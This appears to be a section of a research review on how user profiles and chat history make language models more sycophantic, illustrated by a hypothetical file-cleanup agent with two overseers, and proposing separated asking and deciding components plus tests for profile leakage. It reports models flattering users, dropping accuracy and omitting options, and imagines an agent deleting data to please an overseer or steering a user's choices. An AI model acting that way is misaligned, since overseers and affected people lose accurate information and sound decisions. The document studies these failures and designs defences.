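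| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points | What the comparison tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's profile | +7.0 | Whether a profile changes the response |
| A very different person's profile | +0.3 (not significant) | Whether any profile would do |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 | Whether length alone has the effect |
| The user's past conversations | +1.7 | Whether the model needs an explicit profile |
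| A very different person's past conversations | +2.2 | Whether the conversations have to be this user's |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 | Whether distance weakens the profile |

Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with about 22% of the messages on average. Adding the matching profile raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points, to about 29%. The rate rose for all 14 models, from an increase of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

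The results with the mismatched profile make it unlikely that models become more agreeable whenever they are given any user description. This control isn't perfect, because the messages were designed around one person. If a message mentions twelve years of archive work and the profile describes a teenage mechanic, the contradiction might make a model less agreeable and hide a general effect of including a profile.

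Because models sometimes behave worse in long contexts, the researchers included 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and programming. This text slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, so length can't explain the increases. Personal conversations of the same length raised it, even when they came from a stranger. A mixture with only about 10% personal content had at least as large an effect as entirely personal conversations. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from ordinary chat and doesn't require knowing who the user is. This could still make the agent's judgments differ between Ana and Ben if it discusses its reasons with Ben but exchanges single lines with Ana, because Ben's context will contain far more conversation of this kind.

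A user's tone may matter more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages in which the user seemed to have made up their mind, and with 14% of those that invited criticism. These were different messages, so their claims may have differed too. But if tone explains much of the gap, models could correct Ana less than she needs because of her habit of writing "just delete it".

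The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the measured effects are probably larger than those in ordinary use, because real people reveal themselves less clearly than fictional ones and don't write messages designed to exploit their own profiles. The automated judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 responses. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the annotators did not. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high, but the differences between conditions should be less affected.

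### Advice based on real histories

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people's conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for everyday tasks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then combined each student's history with ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only cases where the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

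| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Claude Sonnet 4 changed much more with the profile than with the full conversations, although the profile only summarized them, so information about the user can't be the whole explanation. Along with the profile, the researchers gave the model an instruction to personalize its response, and they suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the details about the user. An engineer who tells the cleanup agent to adapt to Ben could unintentionally get the same result.

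Two other findings suggest that the models weren't responding to the particular person. Unrelated conversations written by an AI, with no details about any user, raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. In the two models the researchers checked for this, sycophancy also didn't detectably depend on how accurately the model had understood the student's personality.

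Political explanations showed a different pattern. The students rated how closely a model's description of a possible government policy reflected their own views. Adding their history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it inferred nothing. The models thus seem to have both a general tendency to agree and a more specific tendency to mirror the opinions they detect. If the agent mirrored opinions in this way, it might infer from Ana's messages that she dislikes clutter and describe the survey data to fit that view.

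### When the profile contains an opinion

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest shifts. It tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved memories, both, or neither. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotions and preferences. Models were scored on resistance to sycophancy, with 100 meaning full resistance. Adding the profile lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.1 to 0.9 and GPT-5.4's from 76.2 to 10.3. Memories alone lowered their scores only to 44.8 and 72.9.

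To check what caused the shift, the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favored A now favored B. The model's response switched sides in 94.8% of cases. This is convincing evidence that the profile drove the answer, but the profile contained an opinion on the question. It resembles a note saying "Ana thinks old survey data is clutter", which an agent might follow because it treats the note as a preference to serve. A note that Ana is an expert and hates interruptions doesn't give the agent such an opinion to follow.

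The same experiments included questions on school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, which the researchers had rewritten in a conversational style. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. The effect is small, but these errors can't be a sensible adaptation to the user, because the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on who asks.

Profiles also led models to leave out useful options. Wang and colleagues asked models for advice on behalf of 50 fictional people and recorded which useful options they mentioned for each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of them without a profile and 34% with one. The omissions varied with gender, age and physical health. The models didn't necessarily judge the missing options to be bad, since a short list can be good advice. But if the cleanup agent left "archive it" out of its question to Ana because of her profile, direct leakage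 would also distort the evidence it collected from her.

A user's profile can affect a model's judgment without appearing in the response. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to consider, before answering, whether it needed the profile and memories, it stopped making most of its irrelevant references to the user. But its sycophancy score, where higher is better, rose only from 0.4 to 21.0, far below the 55.1 it had without the profile and memories. Someone who checked the cleanup agent's messages for inappropriate mentions of Ben's inexperience could therefore miss most of the problem.

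### Moral ratings and the user's profession

In most of these experiments, the user had an opinion or a self-image that the model could support. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, tried to rule this out by having the user express no moral view. In each of 12,000 conversations, the user sent four messages of ordinary professional reasoning that revealed one of 20 professions, such as judge, physician, casino pit boss or repossession agent. The user then asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong an act was and to reply with only the number. The ten acts came from the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of basic moral rules and included killing, deceiving, breaking a promise and breaking the law.

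GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for depriving someone of pleasure varied by up to 36.8 points depending on the user's profession, and its average rating for breaking the law varied by up to 36.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's largest difference was 21.7 points, also for breaking the law. Both models tended to judge lawbreaking more harshly when the user was a repossession agent or debt collector, and more leniently when the user was a community organizer. Gemini's rating for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly varied.

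The figure of 36.8 compares the most extreme of 20 professions, so two professions picked at random would usually differ by less. Fourie and colleagues also report that the profession explained 73% of the variation in GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of deception, but this doesn't necessarily mean the ratings differed much between professions. The researchers ran the same scripted conversation 30 times, and if a model gives nearly the same rating each time, even a small difference between professions can explain most of the variation.

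Both models were small and did no extended reasoning before answering. The study also has no neutral condition, because in pilot tests the models attributed a profession to the user even after generic messages. It therefore shows that the ratings for a community organizer and a debt collector differed, but not which of them was distorted. The opening messages had to differ in topic as well as profession, and a discussion of unpaid loans might affect a later rating whatever the user's profession, much as the writing task affected models' trade-offs in the study by Trhlik and colleagues.

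### Training a manner instead of supplying a profile

A developer can also train a model to have a certain manner with everyone, without using profiles of individual users. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, showed that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This suggests that changing how a model speaks can also change what it tells people.

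Bhattacharjee and colleagues found one way this can happen. They asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on these instructions and another on instructions that favored the opposite.

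After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a neutral version. The difference went the same way for all 20 qualities and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. However, the researchers had chosen these qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random qualities, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

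Kindness may therefore be less of a problem than instructions that equate it with agreement. An engineer who asks for an agent "supportive of novices" might want it to explain things more gently to Ben. But if training rewards leaving his mistakes uncorrected, the agent may also learn to accept his false belief that someone else has a copy of the survey data.

Models' tendency to agree with users may also come from the preferences of human annotators. In three large collections of human comparisons, people chose the more agreeable response more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. When the user made a mistaken claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection, while in another people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Training on human preferences can therefore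 teach a model to go along with users' mistakes, depending on who gives the feedback and what they see.

### Whether the values changed

The profile test compares an agent's decisions when its beliefs are the same, but none of these studies kept a model's beliefs constant. They compared models' statements, which can differ for several reasons even when the values are the same.

Some of these shifts may reflect reasonable guesses about the user's situation. "Am I old enough to drive?" has different correct answers for different people, and a nurse's report about her own ward deserves more trust than a stranger's. Such guesses could justify some of the extra agreement in SycoDrift, where certain claims concern personal experiences that nobody else can verify. They don't justify accepting false statements about the world nearly as well, and the matching profile also raised inappropriate agreement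 on factual and other knowledge-related messages, from 16.6% to 21.7%. The drop in accuracy on mathematics and general-knowledge questions is also hard to explain this way.

Politeness is harder to rule out. A model might represent the correct answer internally and still avoid contradicting the user. The SycoDrift responses moved toward agreement by about half a step on a seven-step scale. In models that rarely agreed inappropriately, the shift was often from a gentle challenge to a neutral reply. The profile also had a slightly larger effect when it described someone who likes others to agree with them, which would fit models trying to please. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat this result as a correlation because they didn't vary the trait experimentally. Politeness is a weaker explanation in the experiment with professions because the user had expressed no moral opinion, although a model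 could have guessed what a judge would like to hear.

The cleanup agent's politeness matters mainly if it affects what happens to the files. Suppose Ana says the survey data is junk. If the agent replies "That makes sense" and then keeps the data because someone else needs it, its reply was too agreeable but its decision was sound. If it deletes the data to avoid contradicting her, and would have kept it for an overseer with a different profile, this is leakage, even if part of the network represented the data as valuable. The studies in this section measured ratings and written responses, so they don't show how often agreeable words lead to bad actions.

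Some shifts may come from reading the question differently. "Breaking the law" could suggest fraud after a conversation with a debt collector and a peaceful sit-in after one with a community organizer. A model that interpreted the phrase differently could apply the same moral standard in both cases and still give different ratings. The vaguest acts, breaking the law and depriving someone of pleasure, did produce the largest differences. Killing is less ambiguous, though its ratings also had little room to move because they were close to the top of the scale. GPT-4.1-mini even rated breaking the law as worse than killing, especially for users such as judges and repossession agents, and it is difficult to treat such ratings as a settled set of values that then changed.

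In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how models read such questions. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion, work and gender roles. Three versions of the questions named a country: the user said they came from there, asked the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. A fourth version translated the question without naming a country. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the answers moved from those the model gave to the plain English question.

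| Model | Translation only | "I am from..." | "Answer as if you are from..." | "How would someone from... answer?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | 0.216 | 0.255 |

GPT-5.4's shift isn't well explained by the model taking "I am from Jordan" as a request to predict what Jordanians think. If it had, its answers should have moved about as far as its explicit predictions did, and in the same direction, but they moved only about two thirds as far. The explicit predictions also came closer to real survey responses by 0.073, while the answers to a user from the country came closer by only 0.007. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding figures are 0.019 and 0.018, so it may have taken the statement as a request for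 a prediction.

These shifts partly reflect language as well as the user's nationality, because most of the questions were in languages other than English and translation alone had a considerable effect. Still, the results show that a tester should distinguish between telling a model about a user and asking it to speak for that user. Asking a model to answer as if it were Ben would probably exaggerate how much its answers change when it is only talking to him.

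These alternative explanations account least well for the errors on factual questions. The matching profile's effect in SycoDrift is also evidence of a change in what models tell people, though not necessarily in what they would do. The differences between professions are among the largest measured, but they are the weakest evidence of changed values.

### Newer models and narrower profiles

Newer models are not consistently less affected. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with the students' histories or memory profiles, and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed in SycoDrift. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's inappropriate agreement in SycoDrift rose from 24.3% to 33.6% with a matching profile, and GPT-5.4 lost most of its resistance when the profile contained an opinion. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini kept much more, falling from 99.5 to 64.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 49.0 to 1.2 in the same test, although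 the Claude family did comparatively well in SycoDrift. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about another. Developers have released newer models since these studies, so the exact figures are out of date.

None of these studies varied only how a system seeks feedback, which is a more serious limitation for Ana and Ben. The profiles described people's personalities, politics, health, professions and opinions, which give a model much more to agree with than a note about patience and preferred message length, so a narrower profile may well have a smaller effect. But even a narrow profile of Ana would list her as an expert, and one method for writing SycoDrift's messages was to have users extend their expertise to subjects they didn't know. So the agent might defer to Ana about the video exports because she knows the survey data well.

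## Separating the part that asks from the part that decides

The most reliable way to stop the word "expert" from affecting what happens to a folder is to keep it out of the input to the component that decides. An engineer can do this by splitting the cleanup agent into two components. The asking component receives the overseer profile and the conversation, and chooses the questions, explanations and timing. The deciding component ranks the possible actions, and receives only the files, the known facts about them, and the overseers' answers in a standard form. Both components can be the same language model, called twice with different contexts.

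The asking component still has to determine when a question is worth an interruption, so the deciding component may send it any information. Only information sent the other way needs to be restricted.

### One folder, two overseers

Suppose the deciding component starts with a 70% chance that the team wants the survey data deleted. With the usual values (10 for a right deletion, −20 for a wrong one, 0 for keeping), deleting at once is worth 1. An answer that is right with probability a would add 13a − 7. The deciding component passes this formula to the asking component, which takes a and the loss from interrupting from the profile:

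| | Ana, one line | Ben, one line | Ben, with a paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a correct answer | 97% | 70% | 90% |
| Value of the answer | 5.6 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Loss from interrupting | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Net gain from asking | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The asking component sends Ana a one-line question and Ben a paragraph. Ana replies "keep, obviously", and Ben writes four sentences about why he would feel safer keeping the data. The component turns both replies into the same kind of record, which contains the question, the options offered, the answer ("keep") and its reliability.

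The deciding component then applies Bayes' rule. The chance that the team wants the data deleted falls from 70% to 7% after Ana's answer, or to 21% after Ben's. Both figures are below the two-thirds threshold, so the agent keeps the data whoever answered. If the answer had been "delete", the chance would have risen to 99% with Ana or 95% with Ben, and the agent would have deleted the data in either case.

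REVOIR, the question-asking system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, already has one sub-policy for asking and another for acting. But both work from the same conversation, so whatever a user's manner reveals also reaches the acting sub-policy.

### Non-interference

The deciding component should have a property that computer security defines exactly, called non-interference. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined one group of users as non-interfering with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can observe. This can be checked by removing the first group's commands from the history, running the system again, and comparing what the second group observes.

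For the cleanup agent, the profile takes the place of the first group's commands. The result is a variant of the earlier profile test that holds the files and answers fixed instead of the agent's beliefs. If D is the deciding component's ranking, then for any two profiles p and q:

D(files, answers, p) = D(files, answers, q)

A program that never receives the profile automatically satisfies non-interference, but if a model does receive it, a tester can check only the cases they try. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) state a similar requirement for a whole language model, that inputs with the same meaning should produce outputs with the same meaning even when they reveal different user preferences. They score a pair of responses 0 if it meets the requirement and −1 if it doesn't, and propose training models to raise the average score. A model with a high average can still break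 the requirement in some cases, whereas non-interference allows no exceptions.

Requiring non-interference of the whole agent would be too strict, because the profile is supposed to affect which questions Ana gets, and her answers are supposed to affect the decision. The requirement covers only the step from the answers to the ranking, so the answers can still carry information about the profile. A single answer at the end of the day suggests Ana, and five answers about easy folders suggest Ben. On a team of two, a reliability of 97% is enough to identify Ana even if the record omits her name.

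Shrinking the record doesn't solve this, because one bit is enough to tell two people apart. Limiting what the deciding component can do with each field helps more. If a short program applies Bayes' rule, the reliability figure can only change the weight of an answer, while a language model might treat a figure of 97% as a sign that an expert is around to fix mistakes. An engineer could therefore use a language model to estimate facts about the files and leave the final ranking to a formula. Training the two components together for one reward also seems unwise, because they might develop a code in which, for example, the order of the options reveals who is answering.

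With these precautions, the design blocks most direct leakage, but leakage can still occur through the evidence and through the person. If Ana's short question leaves out "archive it", the deciding component receives a misleading answer, although listing the options offered and using anchor questions would limit the damage. If the agent's friendly messages have changed what Ben wants, the "delete" in his record is accurate. Separation could even hide the agent's influence, because the deciding component can't see the messages that led to his answer. The asking component should save the exact wording of its messages so that people can audit them.

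### A working version for factual questions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built something close to this design for questions with correct answers. Their system finds statements such as "I am a high school student" in a request and uses a language model to judge whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer. It removes those that wouldn't and answers the neutral request. It can then adapt the style of that answer to the person, but if a check finds that the meaning has changed, it returns the neutral answer instead.

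The tests covered three models, 18 user identities and four benchmarks. On average, the system reduced differences in performance between identities by 77%. Llama 3.3 answered 80.5% of one benchmark's questions correctly with the system and 80.3% when prompts mentioned no identity, so neutral rewriting didn't reduce its accuracy there. The system could also adjust reading level for a high school student or a PhD while keeping the differences in accuracy small. Directly telling a model to adapt its style increased those differences on two of the three benchmarks used for this test.

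The removal step can make mistakes. People agreed with 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions, but the system once removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Zhang and colleagues also handled only explicit statements of identity, and they note that writing style and expressed preferences can reveal identity too. The cleanup agent's standard records have an advantage over edited messages because they leave out Ana's writing style. However, good results on factual questions are only indirect evidence about decisions that weigh one outcome against another.

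### Facts the decision needs

Under this design, the deciding component lacks facts it sometimes needs, such as how likely Ana is to restore a wrongly deleted folder. An engineer can supply such facts through named fields that people can inspect, each with a stated purpose and source.

Suppose the drive's log shows that Ana restored nine of the last ten folders the agent wrongly deleted. With a harm of 2 when somebody catches a mistake and 20 when nobody does, the expected harm of a wrong deletion is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. The agent should then delete a folder when the chance that this is right exceeds 3.8 / 13.8, or about 28%. The field contains "restores 90%, from the log", and the word "expert" never reaches the deciding component. If Ana stops restoring files, the figure falls and the threshold rises. (Ten cases are few, so a cautious engineer would start with a lower figure.)

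Somebody has to decide which facts deserve a channel. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) made similar decisions for about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They labeled a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either treatment is acceptable. For each "dependent" label, they had to name the specific content that should differ. The team could apply the same rule to channels by requiring anyone who proposes a new field to say which decisions it would change and why. Under that rule, the team would accept the restoration rate but reject "prefers short messages".

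Unexpected information is harder to handle. If Ana adds "the auditors are coming on Tuesday", no field exists for it, yet it matters more than her answer. The asking component could pass it on as a plain statement about the team's situation, without her wording, but every added free-text field can also carry information from her profile to the deciding component.

### Cheaper measures

A team might prefer to keep one model and tell it to use the profile only for tone. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it is a poor safeguard by itself. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which discouraged models from assuming or using the user's identity. It reduced the differences between identities by about 10% on two benchmarks and by 73% on a third, but increased them by 32% on a test of refusing dangerous requests. The 73% reduction came almost entirely from one model, gpt-oss, while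 the reduction for the other two models combined was about 2%.

Another option is to withhold the profile when it might do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who created the SycoDrift test, suggest but did not test the idea that systems may need to gate profiles, summarize them differently or exclude them when a task calls for correction. A gate has to detect that Ana may be wrong before the model has considered her claim, which is difficult in open conversation. Gating is easier for the cleanup agent, which could withhold the profile whenever it ranks actions on files. Withholding the conversation as well would make this nearly the same as the two-part design.

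Hu and colleagues tested filters on OP-Bench. Three had the model judge whether retrieved memories were relevant before it answered, and two others condensed the memories. The methods that helped most improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but often reduced performance on a separate test of using memories correctly, by as much as 8.5%. The gentler methods preserved that performance but improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. Every combination scored well below the same model without memory. Relevance is probably the wrong criterion for the cleanup agent, because a note that Ana manages the archive is relevant to the survey data and could still make the agent too deferential.

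### Training for the same verdict

Consistency training changes the model instead of its input. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a plain question and record the model's answer. They then add an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. A variant trains the model's internal activity on the question, rather than its answer, to match what it was without the cue. The table shows how often models avoided choosing the wrong option that the user suggested:

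| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on internal activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

General knowledge scores mostly held steady. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much, and that the method assumes the model behaves well on the plain question.

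*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows why that assumption matters. Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to models that they had deliberately given bad habits. In models trained to be sycophantic, matching internal activity raised sycophancy by 19 percentage points on average, and only a quarter of all the sycophancy runs reduced it. They think their result differs from the 2025 one because their models were often sycophantic even without a cue, so the training reinforced the habit. The problem was strongest in base Llama models (a rise of 20 points) and nearly absent in the instruction-tuned versions. If the cleanup agent deletes too readily when it has no profile, consistency training could make it do so for everyone, and it would still pass a profile test.

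Demir and colleagues' experiments are closer to Ana and Ben's case because they varied the description of a person rather than an opinion. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a small model more helpful but also increased the differences between its responses to the paired prompts. Part of the cause was the reward model, which scored the same response differently depending on who the prompt mentioned. Their best method for open-ended responses corrects for this by comparing responses under a single prompt. Applied to the cleanup agent, it would take the messages written for Ben, readdress them to Ana, and penalize any gap between their average score and that of the messages written for her:

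penalty = ½ × (average score of Ana's messages − average score of Ben's messages, readdressed to Ana)²

It would add the same term with the names reversed. All four methods that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of the differences, but none prevented it.

Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal decisions, since "delete" for Ana and "keep" for Ben could score the same. The researchers used scores because free text is hard to compare. But the cleanup agent has only a few possible actions, so an engineer could train it directly to give each action the same probability for Ana as for Ben. The researchers also tried a simpler method that matched word probabilities across the two prompts. It did well when the model picked from fixed options and much worse in open-ended writing. That is mildly encouraging for a component that only chooses between "keep" and "delete".

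### Learning from each user's reactions

All these measures become harder to apply if the agent stores what it learns about Ana in its weights. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on people's follow-up messages. After the user replies, the system shows the model that reply and calculates how likely each token of the original response would have been in hindsight:

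signal for a token = ln(probability after seeing the reply / probability before)

If the probability of "Hey" falls from 20% to 5% once the user asks for a formal tone, the signal is ln(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. After just 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked concise and casual summaries, evaluators preferred the adapted model's responses to the original's more than 85% of the time.

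A single signal covers factual errors, missed instructions, tone and preferences. Suppose the agent asks Ana a long question about old exports and she answers, "Too long, just get rid of old stuff." Given that reply, the model would probably have asked a shorter question, or none, and would also have been more likely to delete the exports. The update reinforces all of these changes at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their method implicitly maximizes the reward function of the user in the conversation. Maximizing that function is objective-level adaptation, even if Ana only wanted shorter messages. It is also harder to remove one habit from a model's weights than to leave a user profile out of its context.

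The method may be more precise than this suggests. When a user asked for a formal rewrite, the update mainly penalized informal words, and unrelated replies produced almost no update. But the personalization tests measured how well responses suited the user, not whether the model's other judgments stayed the same. The researchers also warn that the method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. In the two-part design, an engineer could update only the asking component's weights for each person and keep the deciding component the same for everyone.

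### What to reward the asking component for

An asking component that learns from Ana's reactions will learn to please her if training rewards pleasing her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with grading instructions gives some idea of the risk. The largest difference among the 20 qualities was for "supportiveness", where the model trained on the instructions agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than the model trained on their opposite.

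The designers could instead reward the asking component for predicting what the overseer would choose later, given a full description and time to think. Suppose again that Ana is equally likely to want the old files deleted or sorted. She says yes to the leading question ("OK to clear out the old stuff?") almost regardless of which she wants, but her answer to the neutral question matches what she wants 90% of the time. After she answers, the asking component states a probability that she will later choose deletion. Its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if she chooses deletion and 0 otherwise.

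| What the agent asks | Average penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| The leading question | 0.24 |
| The neutral question | 0.09 |

A reward for Ana's approval might favor the leading question, which is quick and pleasant to answer. The prediction reward gives that question almost no credit, because Ana's yes provides so little information. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, which was trained on delayed ratings, offers some support for judging a system by later reactions, although those reactions were ratings rather than considered choices.

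This reward reduces the incentive to steer people but doesn't remove it. If the agent's messages made Ben 95% certain to choose deletion later, the penalty would fall to about 0.05, lower than with the neutral question. The designers should therefore collect the later choice in a way the asking component can't influence. For a random sample of folders, Ben could see a fixed description written by someone else instead of the agent's tailored message, and only those choices would count toward the reward. This applies the counterfactual remedy to single messages, but it can't undo what weeks of earlier messages have done to his preferences. It also takes people's time, so Ana's sample would have to be small.

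### A minimum level of asking

Neither the separation nor the reward protects people who aren't overseers. In REVOIR, the burden of a question includes only the user's reading, writing and trouble with wrong actions. That suits an assistant whose mistakes affect only its user, but on a shared drive, some files may belong to a researcher in another department, and harm to that researcher isn't counted.

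Suppose there is a 2% chance that the researcher needs the folder. Deleting it gains the team 10 if nobody needs it and harms the researcher by 200 if they do. Deleting it without asking has an expected value of 5.8, and a correct answer would raise this to 9.8, so the answer is worth 4. The agent would ask when Ben is on duty, because interrupting Ben subtracts 1, and delete without asking when Ana is on duty, because interrupting Ana subtracts 5. The researcher would then face a 2% chance of losing needed data because Ana dislikes interruptions.

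The rule for asking should therefore not depend on the overseer's profile when somebody else bears the loss. With these figures, a question's burden of 1 on Ben justifies asking whenever the chance that the researcher needs the folder exceeds 0.5%, and the team could apply that threshold whoever is on duty. The asking component could ask more often than the threshold requires, but never less often.

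But Ana may not know what the researcher needs, and requiring the agent to ask her anyway would waste her time without protecting anyone. The agent should ask the researcher and keep the folder until they answer. The team also shouldn't set the limit so low that the agent asks about every folder, because people who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

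## Experiments that could detect leakage

A team that has split its agent in two, or trained it to be consistent, still has to test whether the word "expert" affects what happens to a folder. One experiment isn't enough, because leakage can enter through the evidence, through the person, or directly. Researchers have already run some of the experiments below on language models, though usually to study something else. The others are proposals that combine parts of existing studies.

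| Test | What the tester varies | What it can find | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile swap | The profile, while the folder and the evidence stay the same | Direct leakage | Several groups have run it, mostly on written answers |
| Factorial test | The profile for asking and, separately, the profile for deciding | Leakage through the evidence, and direct leakage | Proposal |
| Replayed conversations | The profile that accompanies a recorded conversation, or the person who gets recorded messages | Whether the questions, their style or their fit to the person made the difference | Proposal |
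| Crossover with real people | Tailored or standard messages, in random order | Leakage through the person | Researchers have run parts of it |
| Planted leakage | The agent, which gets a known fault | Whether the other tests work | Researchers have run it for other faults |

### Swapping the profile

The basic test is to give the agent the same folder and the same evidence twice, once with Ana's profile and once with Ben's, and compare what it does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran SycoDrift this way. They prepared each profile and message in advance and changed nothing in response to the model's replies, so every response had an exact counterpart in the other conditions. Someone testing the cleanup agent would record whether it deletes the folder instead of grading how agreeable it sounds.

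Most of the test folders should be doubtful cases, because clear ones can't reveal a difference in thresholds. The evidence should come from a source other than the overseer, as the signed note about the survey does.

An agent that read only the list of files would pass this test, so the tester also needs decisions in which information about the overseer should matter. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts an assistant's memories of a user by how much they should affect a particular request. A preference for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may matter when ordering dinner, while vegetarianism always matters when ordering dinner. For the cleanup agent, Ana's preference for short messages should not affect what it deletes. A log showing that she restores nine out of ten wrongly deleted folders should make the agent somewhat more willing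 to delete, and an instruction never to delete her drafts should rule out deleting them.

Four further conditions help to explain any difference between Ana's and Ben's results:

- With no profile, the tester can see which of the two profiles moves the agent away from its usual decision.
- With neutral text as long as the profile, such as a page from the drive's backup manual, the tester can see whether extra text alone has an effect.
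- With somebody else's profile, the tester can see whether it matters that the profile describes this overseer.
- With the same profile a second time, the tester can see how often the agent changes its decision for no reason.

*APeB* (2026) used a similar set of conditions to test whether models could predict what shoppers bought. GPT-4.1 picked the right product over a similar one 68.3% of the time when given only the search, 67.7% when also given an equally long history from another shopper, and 79.3% when given the shopper's own history instead, so the improvement came from what the history contained. A shopping assistant should show this pattern, but the cleanup agent should make the same decision in all three conditions unless the profile contains a relevant fact.

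Another person's profile is a weaker control than it seems, because it can also differ in subject matter. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a model sort a user's news articles into categories, with six earlier articles as context. Accuracy was 10.1 percentage points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's, which covered different subjects. The gap was still 8.7 points when the researchers supplied only the six category labels, without the articles. With artificial histories that matched the user's in category and content, the gap shrank to 0.9 points.

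Ana's profile probably mentions the survey archive and a stranger's probably doesn't, so if the agent decides differently with the stranger's profile, it may be responding to a different person or merely to the missing mention of the archive. A better comparison would be the profile of someone who manages the same archive but has plenty of time for questions.

Removing the profile can also give misleading results. When Romanova and colleagues hid the history from a model that had always had one, accuracy fell by 4.8 points. A model trained from the start without histories did only 2.3 points worse than the original, so about half of the history's apparent benefit came from the first model's learned reliance on it. If the cleanup agent's developers always trained it with a profile, its behavior without one may be just as unrepresentative of an agent trained without profiles.

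The tester should change one feature of the profile at a time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changed the patient's gender and name together and then each separately, while keeping the medical details the same. For Ana, these features would be the label "expert", the label "impatient" and her terse writing. Fourie and colleagues also kept the opening messages for their 20 professions within a few words of the same length. The sentence that introduces the profile should also stay the same, because Wedgwood and colleagues found that telling a model about a user changed its answers less than asking it to answer as that user.

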